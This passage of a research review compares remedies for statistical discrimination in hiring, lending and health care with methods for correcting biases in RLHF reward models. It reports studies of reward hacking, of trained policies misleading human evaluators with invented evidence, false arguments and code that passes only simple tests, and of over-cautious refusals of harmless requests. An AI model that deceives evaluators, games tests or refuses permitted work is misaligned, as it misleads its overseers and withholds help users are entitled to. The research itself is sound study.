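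*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length in these methods did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the pattern across training methods and model sizes. It also describes work in which retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed the problem, though each round helped less than the one before.

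Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can safely take a policy. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and ln M),

where K is the permitted drift and M is the number of comparisons. Beyond a drift of about ln M, the data contain no more information for the policy to use. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more units of drift. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, formulas of this kind explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance.

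The theory sets an upper limit on what any policy could gain from the data, but it does not by itself imply that a policy will lose those gains. A policy can lose them if training continues to optimize the proxy's scores after reaching the limit instead of stopping there.

### Convincing instead of correct

The gold score in these experiments came from a machine. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would be fooled as well. Models either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program. The table shows how much training the models changed the evaluators' verdicts, in percentage points.

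| Task and source of reward | Approval of all outputs | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | +23.5 |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | +24.1 |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | +18.3 |

Correctness barely improved. The policies invented evidence and attributed it to the stories, built consistent but false arguments, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones.

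Many researchers cited this as a case of misleading behaviour emerging from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code had cut the stories so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward models' input did not include the stories.

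With the full stories, a newer base model and a chance to reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. With the newer model but the stories cut again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So missing information explains why the policy could not improve, but may not fully explain why the original policy got worse.

Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text. That is a realistic limitation for a judge, but the published paper had not mentioned it. In the programming setting, the critics found that about 30 percent of the problem descriptions had been cut. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study,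 so the programming result remains open.

The original story experiment is best read as an extreme case of Phelps's model. A reward model without the story has almost no signal of correctness, so g is close to zero and it mostly scores how convincing the argument sounds. A policy without the story cannot improve its answer, so it can only make its argument more convincing. When the story was restored, answering correctly became a practical way to earn reward.

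### What the judge gets wrong and what training adds

Sycophancy starts with the judge. If annotators prefer agreement, a faithful reward model will reward it, and training then determines how common it becomes. The shortfall that Phelps's g measures also comes from the judge's inference, since it would exist even if nobody changed an answer to suit the score.

In the list example, the judge may have given lists the correct weight, and the rise from 20 to 65 percent would then be the policy's response to that weight. The increase does harm if the new lists lack the content that made the old ones better, or if they go to people who wanted prose. A low b, repeated rounds and the spread of a habit between prompts all make the response larger without any change in the reward model. Frankel and Kartik's advice to put less weight on data that people can manipulate applies to this part of the problem.

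The gold score falls only when the reward model overrates some unusual answers and optimisation makes those answers common. While they are rare, they do little damage. More accurate labels for ordinary answers may not correct these errors. A developer could measure them by having experts grade the policy's answers from before and after training. If the reward model is much less accurate on the answers from after training, the policy has moved to answers that the reward model cannot score reliably.

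## Field studies of remedies in hiring, lending and health care

If employers judge applicants by race because they lack better information, a government can try to change what employers know, how they use that knowledge, or what hiring results they must reach. Researchers have studied all three kinds of policy, and some policies had the opposite of the intended effect.

### Hiding criminal records

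Many American job applications include a box that applicants must tick if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws forbid the question on applications, though employers may still check records later in hiring. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with records and, because Black men are more likely to have one, narrow the racial gap in employment. But in Phelps's model, an employer who can't see a record may guess at it from the applicant's race.

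Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested this in New Jersey and New York City, where laws covering private employers took effect in 2015. They sent nearly 15,000 online applications for entry-level jobs from invented young men, before and after the laws. They paired Black and white names, as Bertrand and Mullainathan had done, and assigned felony convictions at random. Some companies had never asked about records, so the laws changed nothing for them. Agan and Starr subtracted the change in the racial gap at those companies to remove the effect of anything else that had changed, such as the season.

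Agan (2018), in *Criminal Records as a Barrier to Employment*, gives the callback rates at companies that had to remove the box.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law, with a conviction | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Before the law, without a conviction | 13.4% | 14.1% |
| After the law, record hidden | 10.3% | 14.8% |

White applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than Black applicants before ban-the-box laws took effect and 43 percent more afterwards, according to the published version of the study, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). Black applicants without a conviction lost the most, and white applicants with one gained the most.

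We can check whether employers guessed accurately about criminal records. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25 percent of Black Americans and 6 percent of other Americans have a felony conviction. If employers had weighted their old callback rates for applicants with and without convictions by those shares, the new rates would have been about 12.1 percent for Black applicants and 13.8 percent for white ones. The actual rate for Black applicants is what we would expect if 57 percent of them had convictions. Young men applying for entry-level jobs probably have more convictions than the whole population, and doubling both shares would lower the expected rates to 10.7 percent for Black applicants and 13.5 percent for white ones. But white applicants got more callbacks than those with clean records had before. The published study concludes that employers probably had exaggerated impressions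 of a real difference, which makes this a case of inaccurate statistical discrimination.

The experiment used invented applicants, so it could not show who got the jobs. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, measured employment with a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households from 2004 to 2014. They compared places that adopted ban-the-box laws with places that had not, before and after adoption. Employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to work, which suggests that employers were avoiding people they thought likely to have criminal records rather than Black workers in general.

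Later studies cast doubt on the fall in employment. In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) extended the same survey data to 2019 and found no statistically significant effect over the whole period. They found a fall of three to four points up to 2014, but it came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. They consider an effect of that size implausible because so few people hold such jobs.

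Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the coding of the laws. Doleac and Hansen's result still held in the original survey, but Burton and Wasser found no detectable effect in the much larger American Community Survey. Doleac and Hansen had distrusted the larger survey because its employment questions changed in 2008. Burton and Wasser examined the two surveys' samples and weights but found no explanation there for the different results.

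Ban-the-box laws may also do little for people with criminal records. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, followed about 300,000 people with records in Washington State and found that Seattle's 2013 law had a negligible effect on their jobs and pay. Employers could still reject applicants after a later background check, and many people with records may already have been applying only to firms that accept them. However, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*, a national study found that bans limited to public jobs helped people with records and did not encourage racial stereotyping.

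The matched applications are strong evidence that some employers used race as a substitute for the criminal record. The results of the employment studies differ too much to establish whether Black men lost jobs overall. Hiding a fact is most likely to backfire when employers still care about it, can see something else that seems to predict it, and can fill their jobs without the people they reject on that basis. Doleac and Hansen found smaller losses where Black people made up more of the population and when unemployment was low, perhaps because employers could not fill their jobs while turning away a whole group.

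### Giving employers a better test

The opposite remedy is to give employers more information about applicants. Many people expect this to hurt minority applicants when the information comes from a test on which those applicants score lower on average. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studied a retail chain that introduced such a test in its 1,363 stores between June 1999 and June 2000.

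Store managers had relied on a paper form and an interview. The company added a test of 100 personality questions, which took applicants about 20 minutes and gave the manager a score marked green, yellow or red. The company strongly discouraged managers from hiring anyone in the red group, the lowest quarter, and fewer than 1 percent of new workers came from it. Because stores adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare stores that already had it with those that did not yet.

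Workers hired with the test stayed 10 to 12 percent longer. Half of all workers at the chain left within 99 days, so the typical worker stayed about ten days longer. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower than white applicants, but the racial mix of hires did not change, and workers of all groups stayed longer.

A calculation with Phelps's formula helps explain this. Suppose equal numbers of people apply from groups A and B, average quality is 0.3 lower in group B, and the variance of quality in each group is 1. Employers hire one applicant in 11, as this chain did. A better test raises g, the weight an employer can put on an individual's own results, from 0.3 to 0.6.

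| What employers believe at the start | Group B's share of jobs before the test | Group B's share after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's average is 0.3 lower, which is correct | 27% | 33% |
| Both groups have the same average | 43% | 40% |

Employers in the top row already knew about the difference, so they learned nothing new from group B's low average score. The test mainly helped them find the strong applicants in group B, whom they had been marking down. Employers in the bottom row had been overrating group B, so it lost some jobs once they had more accurate scores. In Autor and Scarborough's model also, a test will not harm a group as long as its results are no more negative about that group than the employer's existing judgement.

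Black employment rose by 7 to 30 percent when employers required drug tests, according to a 2015 study by Abigail Wozniak that Doleac and Hansen describe. Employers seem to have overestimated drug use among Black applicants, and the tests let applicants who didn't use drugs prove it.

The main doubt about the retail study is how widely its result applies, since it covers one company and one personality test and measures productivity only by how long workers stayed. Scarborough worked for the firm that sold the test and supplied the data, though the agreement with that firm required only that the findings be factually accurate, and Autor chose which company to study. A test on which minority applicants scored much lower than their work justified would fail the condition and could reduce minority hiring, even if it predicted performance well on average.

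### Estimating with the trait and predicting without it

Lenders and government agencies often use statistical models to make decisions, and they usually leave race out of the models to avoid discrimination. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) instead propose including race when estimating the model, then making every prediction as if each person had the average value of the race variable.

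To see why this helps, suppose an agency wants to predict how many weeks people will stay unemployed. Half of them belong to group B, and 80 percent of group B live in the north of the city, compared with 20 percent of group A. The true averages follow the formula

weeks = 10 + 4 (if in group B) + 2 (if living in the north).

The extra two weeks might reflect a long journey to most jobs, and the extra four might reflect discrimination by employers.

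If the agency drops group membership, the model can use only the address. In the north, members of group A are unemployed for 12 weeks on average, and members of group B for four weeks longer. Since 80 percent of people in the north belong to group B, the model predicts 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 15.2 weeks for everyone there. For everyone else it predicts 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.8. Living in the north now appears to add 4.4 weeks instead of two, because the address partly stands in for group membership. The model predicts 15.2 weeks for a member of group A who lives in the north, although the true average for such people is 12.

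Pope and Sydnor's procedure keeps the correct two weeks for the address and gives everyone half of the four weeks for group membership. The table compares the options, and its last column shows how much each rule's average squared error exceeds the full model's.

| Rule | Prediction in the north | Prediction elsewhere | Average gap between groups | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use both facts | 16 for B, 12 for A | 14 for B, 10 for A | 5.20 | 0 |
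| Drop group membership | 15.2 | 10.8 | 2.64 | 2.56 |
| Pope and Sydnor's procedure | 14 | 12 | 1.20 | 4.00 |
| Drop group membership and address | 13 | 13 | 0 | 7.40 |

The procedure is somewhat less accurate than dropping only group membership, because the agency gives up the information about race that the address carried. But it is much more accurate than banning the address as well, an advantage Pope and Sydnor claim for their method. They illustrate it with data from a programme that uses predictions to refer unemployed workers to job-search services, though they did not change the programme's decisions.

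The strongest objection to the procedure is legal. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie describe a mainstream view that any use of a protected trait in such a model violates the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. They dispute that view and argue that the strict alternative, excluding race and everything correlated with it, is unlikely to work because nearly all inputs to these models are correlated with race.

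The procedure works only if the agency has records of the trait and can separate its effect from those of the other inputs. If everyone in group B lived in the north and everyone in group A lived elsewhere, no amount of data would show how much of the difference came from the address. If the address matters more for one group than for the other in the model, using an average value of race is not enough. The procedure also leaves a gap of 1.2 weeks that comes from where people live, and anyone who blames past segregation for where they live may still object to that gap.

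### Requiring equal outcomes

Under a quota, employers must promote a set number of people, whatever they believe about them. In Coate and Loury's model, this could give members of a distrusted group more reason to become qualified and eventually prove the employers wrong. But Coate and Loury showed that a quota can also discourage workers from becoming qualified, because they expect to be promoted anyway.

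Both results can occur in the earlier numerical example, where 40 percent of the distrusted group were qualified but only 16 percent won promotion, compared with 79 percent of the trusted group. Only unqualified workers could clearly fail the test. Suppose a law now requires employers to promote the same share of both groups, and the distrusted group makes up less than about 19 percent of workers. Employers then lose less by promoting more of that group than by promoting fewer people from the trusted one.

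To reach 79 percent at once, employers have to promote the 58 percent of the distrusted group who passed or had an ambiguous result, and half of those who clearly failed. An unqualified worker now has a 65 percent chance of promotion. Becoming qualified raises that to 100 percent, a gain of only 35 points, so 35 percent of the next cohort invest. Employers must then promote an even larger share of those who fail, and the proportion who invest gradually falls to 30 percent and stays there. Promotion rates are equal, but fewer people are qualified than before the quota, and the employers' low opinion of the group is correct.

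A quota of 58 percent does much better. Employers can meet it without promoting anyone who clearly failed. Becoming qualified then raises a worker's chance of promotion by 70 percentage points, and 70 percent of the next group invest. Employers now profit from promoting everyone with a pass or an ambiguous result, so they promote 79 percent of the group without being forced to. In this example, a quota succeeds if employers can meet it by promoting people with ambiguous results, but backfires if they have to promote people who clearly failed.

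Quotas may end inequality that comes from self-fulfilling beliefs. But Fang and Moro report from the wider theoretical literature that unequal outcomes typically remain possible even after employers comply, and that policies designed to rule them out depend on special assumptions.

Conrad Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied American workplaces that came under federal affirmative-action rules because their owners did business with the government. The Black share of employees rose an average of 0.8 percentage points in the first five years, and kept growing at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. Miller argues that employers had learned to screen applicants better. This field evidence is more encouraging than the laboratory experiment by Dianat and colleagues, in which discrimination returned soon after a subsidy ended. But the federal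 rules set goals instead of strict quotas, and we can't tell from the employment figures whether more Black workers had invested in skills.

### Predicting need instead of cost

Sometimes the problem is what a model predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program, which did not use race, predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

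The researchers compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

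Obermeyer and colleagues then trained similar models to predict different outcomes from the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the program's developer to try a score that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 percent.

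The developer, Optum, called the conclusions misleading and said that doctors were supposed to consider the cost score together with other information. This is a fair point about the score's intended use, but it does not explain why a score for a programme meant to help the sickest patients should favour healthier ones. A more serious problem is that patients who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the number of recorded conditions also depends on access to care. The researchers partly addressed this with measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score. Even an accurate measure of illness might not identify the patients who would benefit most from extra care.

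The remedy worked because the records contained a measure closer to the programme's purpose. An employer whose only record of performance is ratings from biased supervisors has no such measure and would first have to collect better data.

### Searching for a less harmful model

A lender can also look for a different model while keeping the same data and goal. Suppose 800 applicants would repay a loan, 200 from group B and 600 from group A, and two models each wrongly reject 60 of them. One model rejects 40 from group B (20 percent) and 20 from group A (3 percent). The other rejects 15 from group B and 45 from group A, or 7.5 percent of each. If the models also approve the same number of bad loans, the lender loses nothing by switching to the second. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) applies a similar standard to single variables. If a model is just as accurate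 without a variable that correlates with sex, the model without it is a less discriminatory alternative, which matters at the third step of a disparate-impact case.

Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024) developed a way to search for such models in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. The user sets limits on the lender's errors, and the method searches within those limits for the model with the smallest gap between groups. It either produces a better model or proves that none exists. Tests on consumer-finance data showed that ordinary models can discriminate more than the lender's business requires. The proof covers only linear models that use the same inputs, so a different type of model or a new source of data might still do better.

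Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas (2025) raise another difficulty in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* A model that would have been fairer to past applicants is easy to find but may not be fairer to new ones. Suppose a lender tries 100 models on 200 past applicants from each group, and every model really favours group A by 10 percentage points. Chance alone would move each measured gap by about five points in either direction. If these errors were unrelated, the model with the smallest measured advantage for group A would probably seem to favour group B slightly. In practice the errors are related because all the models score the same people, but the lender still needs to test the chosen model on applicants who weren't used in the search.

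Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition can settle whether an alternative exists, and that courts will have to ask whether a firm's search was reasonable. They also show that finding the best possible model can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. They think this limit is weak in practice, since a firm can improve on its current model without finding the best one.

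A search also has to cover more than one protected group. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* warns that a model chosen to reveal as little as possible about sex may reveal more about race, and suggests choosing the model that reveals the least on average across protected traits. An average can hide a large disparity for one group, so a lender would still need to check each group separately.

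## The same remedies tried on reward models

Researchers have tried counterparts of most of these remedies on reward models. Their trials can be better controlled than those in hiring, because they can train the same policy with and without a remedy.

### Deducting points for length

Ban-the-box laws hide a fact from employers. Nobody can hide an answer's length from a reward model, which needs the whole text, but a developer can deduct points for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training policies to maximise

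score − k × (number of tokens) / 100.

Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process, and k is the penalty for every 100 of them. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues audited. Each run lasted 600 steps, and the researchers tested each value of k in four runs with different random seeds.

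| | Before training | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The heavier penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points. Training without the penalty caused no such drop. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the decline on open questions.

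The proposed explanation is that reward models favour confident answers and that hedging adds length. An opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about ten tokens, which lowers the score by 0.8 points when k is 8. Both effects then push the policy to drop it. This is bias substitution, in which suppressing one proxy leads training to exploit a correlated one. Similarly, employers in the ban-the-box experiment relied more on race when they could no longer see criminal records.

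The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence caused either change. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for accuracy at k = 8 runs from 29 to 52 percent and the experiment covered only one policy and one reward model.

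Side effects may also vary. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that when Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar penalty on other models, the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals.

Deducting points therefore transfers to reward models about as badly as hiding criminal records did, at least when the deduction is large. The deductions of 4 and 8 were not estimates of how much the reward model overvalued length, so the higher one may have been too large. A developer can check by trying smaller deductions. If quality recovers, the original deduction was too large; otherwise, the deduction is probably removing useful information along with the bias.

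### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually test such a correction on a fixed set of answers. They might find that scores no longer rise with length and that the reward model picks the better answer as often as before. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no result of this kind can reliably distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution or from overcorrection, which means removing so much of a feature's influence that answers get worse.

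A simplified version of the proof uses answers with three features: length, confidence and content. The reward model adds them up, although only content matters, and the correction removes length from the sum. Suppose that the features have normal distributions with a variance of 1 in the starting model's answers. From the optimal-policy formula, the correction then changes the average content of the trained policy's answers by

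−(covariance of length and content) / b,

where b is again the strength of the drift penalty. The same formula gives the change in confidence if we replace content with confidence. The table sets b to 1 and adapts the numbers from the proof.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with content | Change in confidence | Change in content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
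| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better content, but more confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

These covariances describe the starting model's answers, not the test set. The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so the test results are too. They would be the same even if the developer knew the exact quality of every answer in the test set. In the last two rows, the starting model's longer answers have better content, so rewarding length had been helping somewhat.

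Fixed test sets still have some use despite the proof. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and used other reward models to judge the results. Accuracy on a standard test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with success at picking the best of several answers and 0.61 with success in reinforcement learning. A developer can also estimate what training will do by using a test set made of the starting model's own answers, but the estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

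A more direct test is to train one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then measure how their answers differ in quality and in other features such as confidence and sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the paper defines the outcomes by these differences. The paper also recommends repeating the test with at least two different starting models.

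This test requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model, and it can't rule out a shift to a feature nobody measured. The paper's definitions also count any change in an irrelevant feature as a redirection, even a welcome change such as a fall in overconfidence.

A lender searching for a less discriminatory model has to test it on new applicants. A developer correcting a reward model has a harder task, because the correction changes which answers the model will score.

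The paper also surveys 30 published methods for reducing biases. For five, there is evidence that quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the paper's own tests. Another twelve improved the trained policy's results, but their evaluations did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. For the remaining thirteen, there was too little evidence about trained policies to classify them. Some of the 30 methods may well have succeeded, but the published evidence is not enough to show it.

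### Estimating with length, then neutralising it

Pope and Sydnor's procedure for lenders and public agencies includes race when estimating a model, then neutralises it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did much the same with length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval was a popular test in which a version of GPT-4 compared a language model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The judge favoured long answers, so developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier.

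The researchers fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + length + instruction).

The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference),

where φ measures how strongly length sways the judge for that model. The tanh function levels off, so the first extra hundred words count for more than the fifth. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

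Suppose the model term is −0.5, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the judge should prefer the model's answers σ(0.26), or 56 percent, of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to σ(−0.5), or 38 percent. If length had been left out from the start, the model term would have absorbed its effect, just as an address absorbs the effect of race when a lender drops race from its formula.

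The correction made the test much harder to manipulate. Asking one version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed moved its uncorrected win rate between 22.9 and 64.3 percent, but its corrected rate only between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The correction also raised the correlation between the test's ranking of models and the ranking by human voters on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

Chatbot Arena later introduced a similar control for style. But the control for length is incomplete. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Yuan and colleagues (2025) could still move the corrected win rate between 23 and 29 percent for one model that followed length instructions.

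Unlike a lender, who fits a model to actual repayments, Dubois and colleagues fitted theirs to the verdicts of a biased judge. Setting the length term to zero leaves the judge's other biases in place and may remove credit for useful detail that only a longer answer can contain.

Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reward models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. They fit a smooth curve that predicted a response's score from its length, then subtracted the prediction from the score. In their own tests, training policies on the corrected scores raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points.

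*Reward Bias Substitution* tested this correction on five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 answers to every prompt. When answers to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On arithmetic problems it rose from 0.08 to 0.10, and one reward model's choices fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent correct.

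Suppose, for example, that requests for essays get long answers with high scores and simple factual questions get short answers with low scores, but length makes no difference to the score among answers to the same prompt. A curve of score against length, fitted to all the answers together, slopes upward. Subtracting it from the scores then penalises the longer answers to each prompt, even though their length had not raised their scores.

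The regression remedy also works for reward models if developers estimate the effect of length among answers to the same prompt. AlpacaEval's formula does this by using the difference in length between two answers to one instruction. The test of the curve method used its default strength. Adjusting the strength might have given better results, but a weaker correction would still have mixed differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt.

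### Adding examples in which the proxy loses

Employers in the experiment by Bohren and colleagues changed their wage offers after learning each group's true average performance. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct reward models with new evidence, using a method they call counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs from the models' training data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The chosen answer stayed the same, so each new pair showed an answer without the feature preferred to one with it. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

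Average miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. The results varied widely by feature.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

The method worked best for vagueness and jargon, which people dislike and the reward models had not penalised enough. It did harm for lists and agreement. The reward models had already favoured lists about as much as people did, and agreement slightly less. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the harm in both cases to overcorrection.

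The design of the new pairs makes overcorrection likely, because the answer with the added feature always loses. A reward model can learn that a list is a sign of a bad answer, when the developer wanted it to learn only that a list is not evidence either way. Developers could avoid this by adding an equal number of pairs in which the better answer has the list. They could also adjust the mix to match people's preferences.

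The human votes are noisy, so the smaller changes may not mean much. The researchers did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so we don't know whether the improvement would persist through training.

Developers can also balance the existing data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues tried this on three datasets. On one, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, where guessing would give 50. Before balancing, the model had apparently learned mostly to prefer longer answers. On another dataset, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, but the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

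Correcting beliefs with new evidence therefore also works on reward models, but only if the evidence is balanced. Bohren and colleagues could give employers the true averages, whereas developers have to decide what the right preference is before they can write examples that teach it.

### Teaching a reward model what causes quality

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use ideas from causal inference to separate the features that make an answer better from those that merely accompany good answers. Three of them add training pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but with different designs:

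- RRM (2025) adds pairs that include answers to other prompts. An attractive format can't win these pairs by itself, because the answer also has to address the question.
- The method of Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) adds pairs that help the reward model tell the effect of length from the effect of content.
- CROME (2026) asks a language model what makes an answer to each question good, and uses its reply to build new pairs.

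*Reward Bias Substitution* collects their results. The table shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates of policies trained with the original and the improved reward models.

| Method | Original reward model | Improved reward model |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Kim, Oh and Lee | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| CROME | 52.4% | 59.9% |

These are large gains, and all three policies also wrote shorter answers. The rows cannot be compared with each other because the policies differ. Each result comes from one policy family and has no measure of uncertainty.

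The remedies may also have side effects. RRM's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. When CROME's reward model picked the best of several answers, it chose refusals to harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the original did.

Two other methods change the training objective. FiMi-RM (2026) learns how the score depends on length, even when the relationship is nonlinear, and trains the reward model to remove that dependence. It raised length-controlled win rates in all seven settings tested, with shorter answers. CRM (2025) penalises a reward model when the distribution of its scores depends on an irrelevant feature. One version reduced bias and improved accuracy on reviews, but another lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, possibly because a training run failed.

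Ng and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical guarantee that their method finds the true causes of quality, but only if the developer has correctly assumed which features affect which others. Preference data cannot confirm that assumption. If detailed answers are always long, for example, the developer cannot tell from the labels whether people wanted the detail or the length. Pope and Sydnor's procedure has the same weakness when everyone in one group lives in the same part of the city. Developers can often solve the problem by writing a detailed short answer and a vague long one, but an agency cannot move people to find out how much their address matters.

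### Removing a feature inside the network

Developers can also try to remove a reward model's own record of a feature. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for long correct answers, did the same for short correct answers to the same questions, and took the difference. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference is a direction p that roughly represents length. For any new answer with the list h, they replace h with

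h − α (p · h) p,

where p · h measures how far h points in the direction p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), full removal with α = 1 gives (0, 4), and half removal gives (1.5, 4). The score then comes from the altered list, and nobody has to retrain the reward model.

The method worked well for length. On arithmetic problems, it reduced the gap in accuracy between short and long correct solutions, both for DeBERTa, which had favoured long ones, and for the newer reward models, which had penalised them. On RewardBench 2, DeBERTa's correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Skywork-Llama-8B's rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if the method had removed an unwarranted penalty on length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

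The researchers also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five reward models, but AllenAI's won only 46.2 percent of comparisons with its uncorrected version. On arithmetic, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose by 3.6 points, while the newer models' accuracy hardly changed.

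The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. After the correction, the reward models tended to prefer direct answers when they could identify the correct one and hedged answers when they could not. The method was less reliable when answers came with a stated confidence of low, medium or high. Full removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preference for confidence already contained useful information. Half removal left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. The method reduced bias related to the order of answer options in three of the five models.

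Subtracting one fixed direction failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. How far a judge should trust a user's suggestion depends on how certain the judge is, and a fixed subtraction can't adjust for that.

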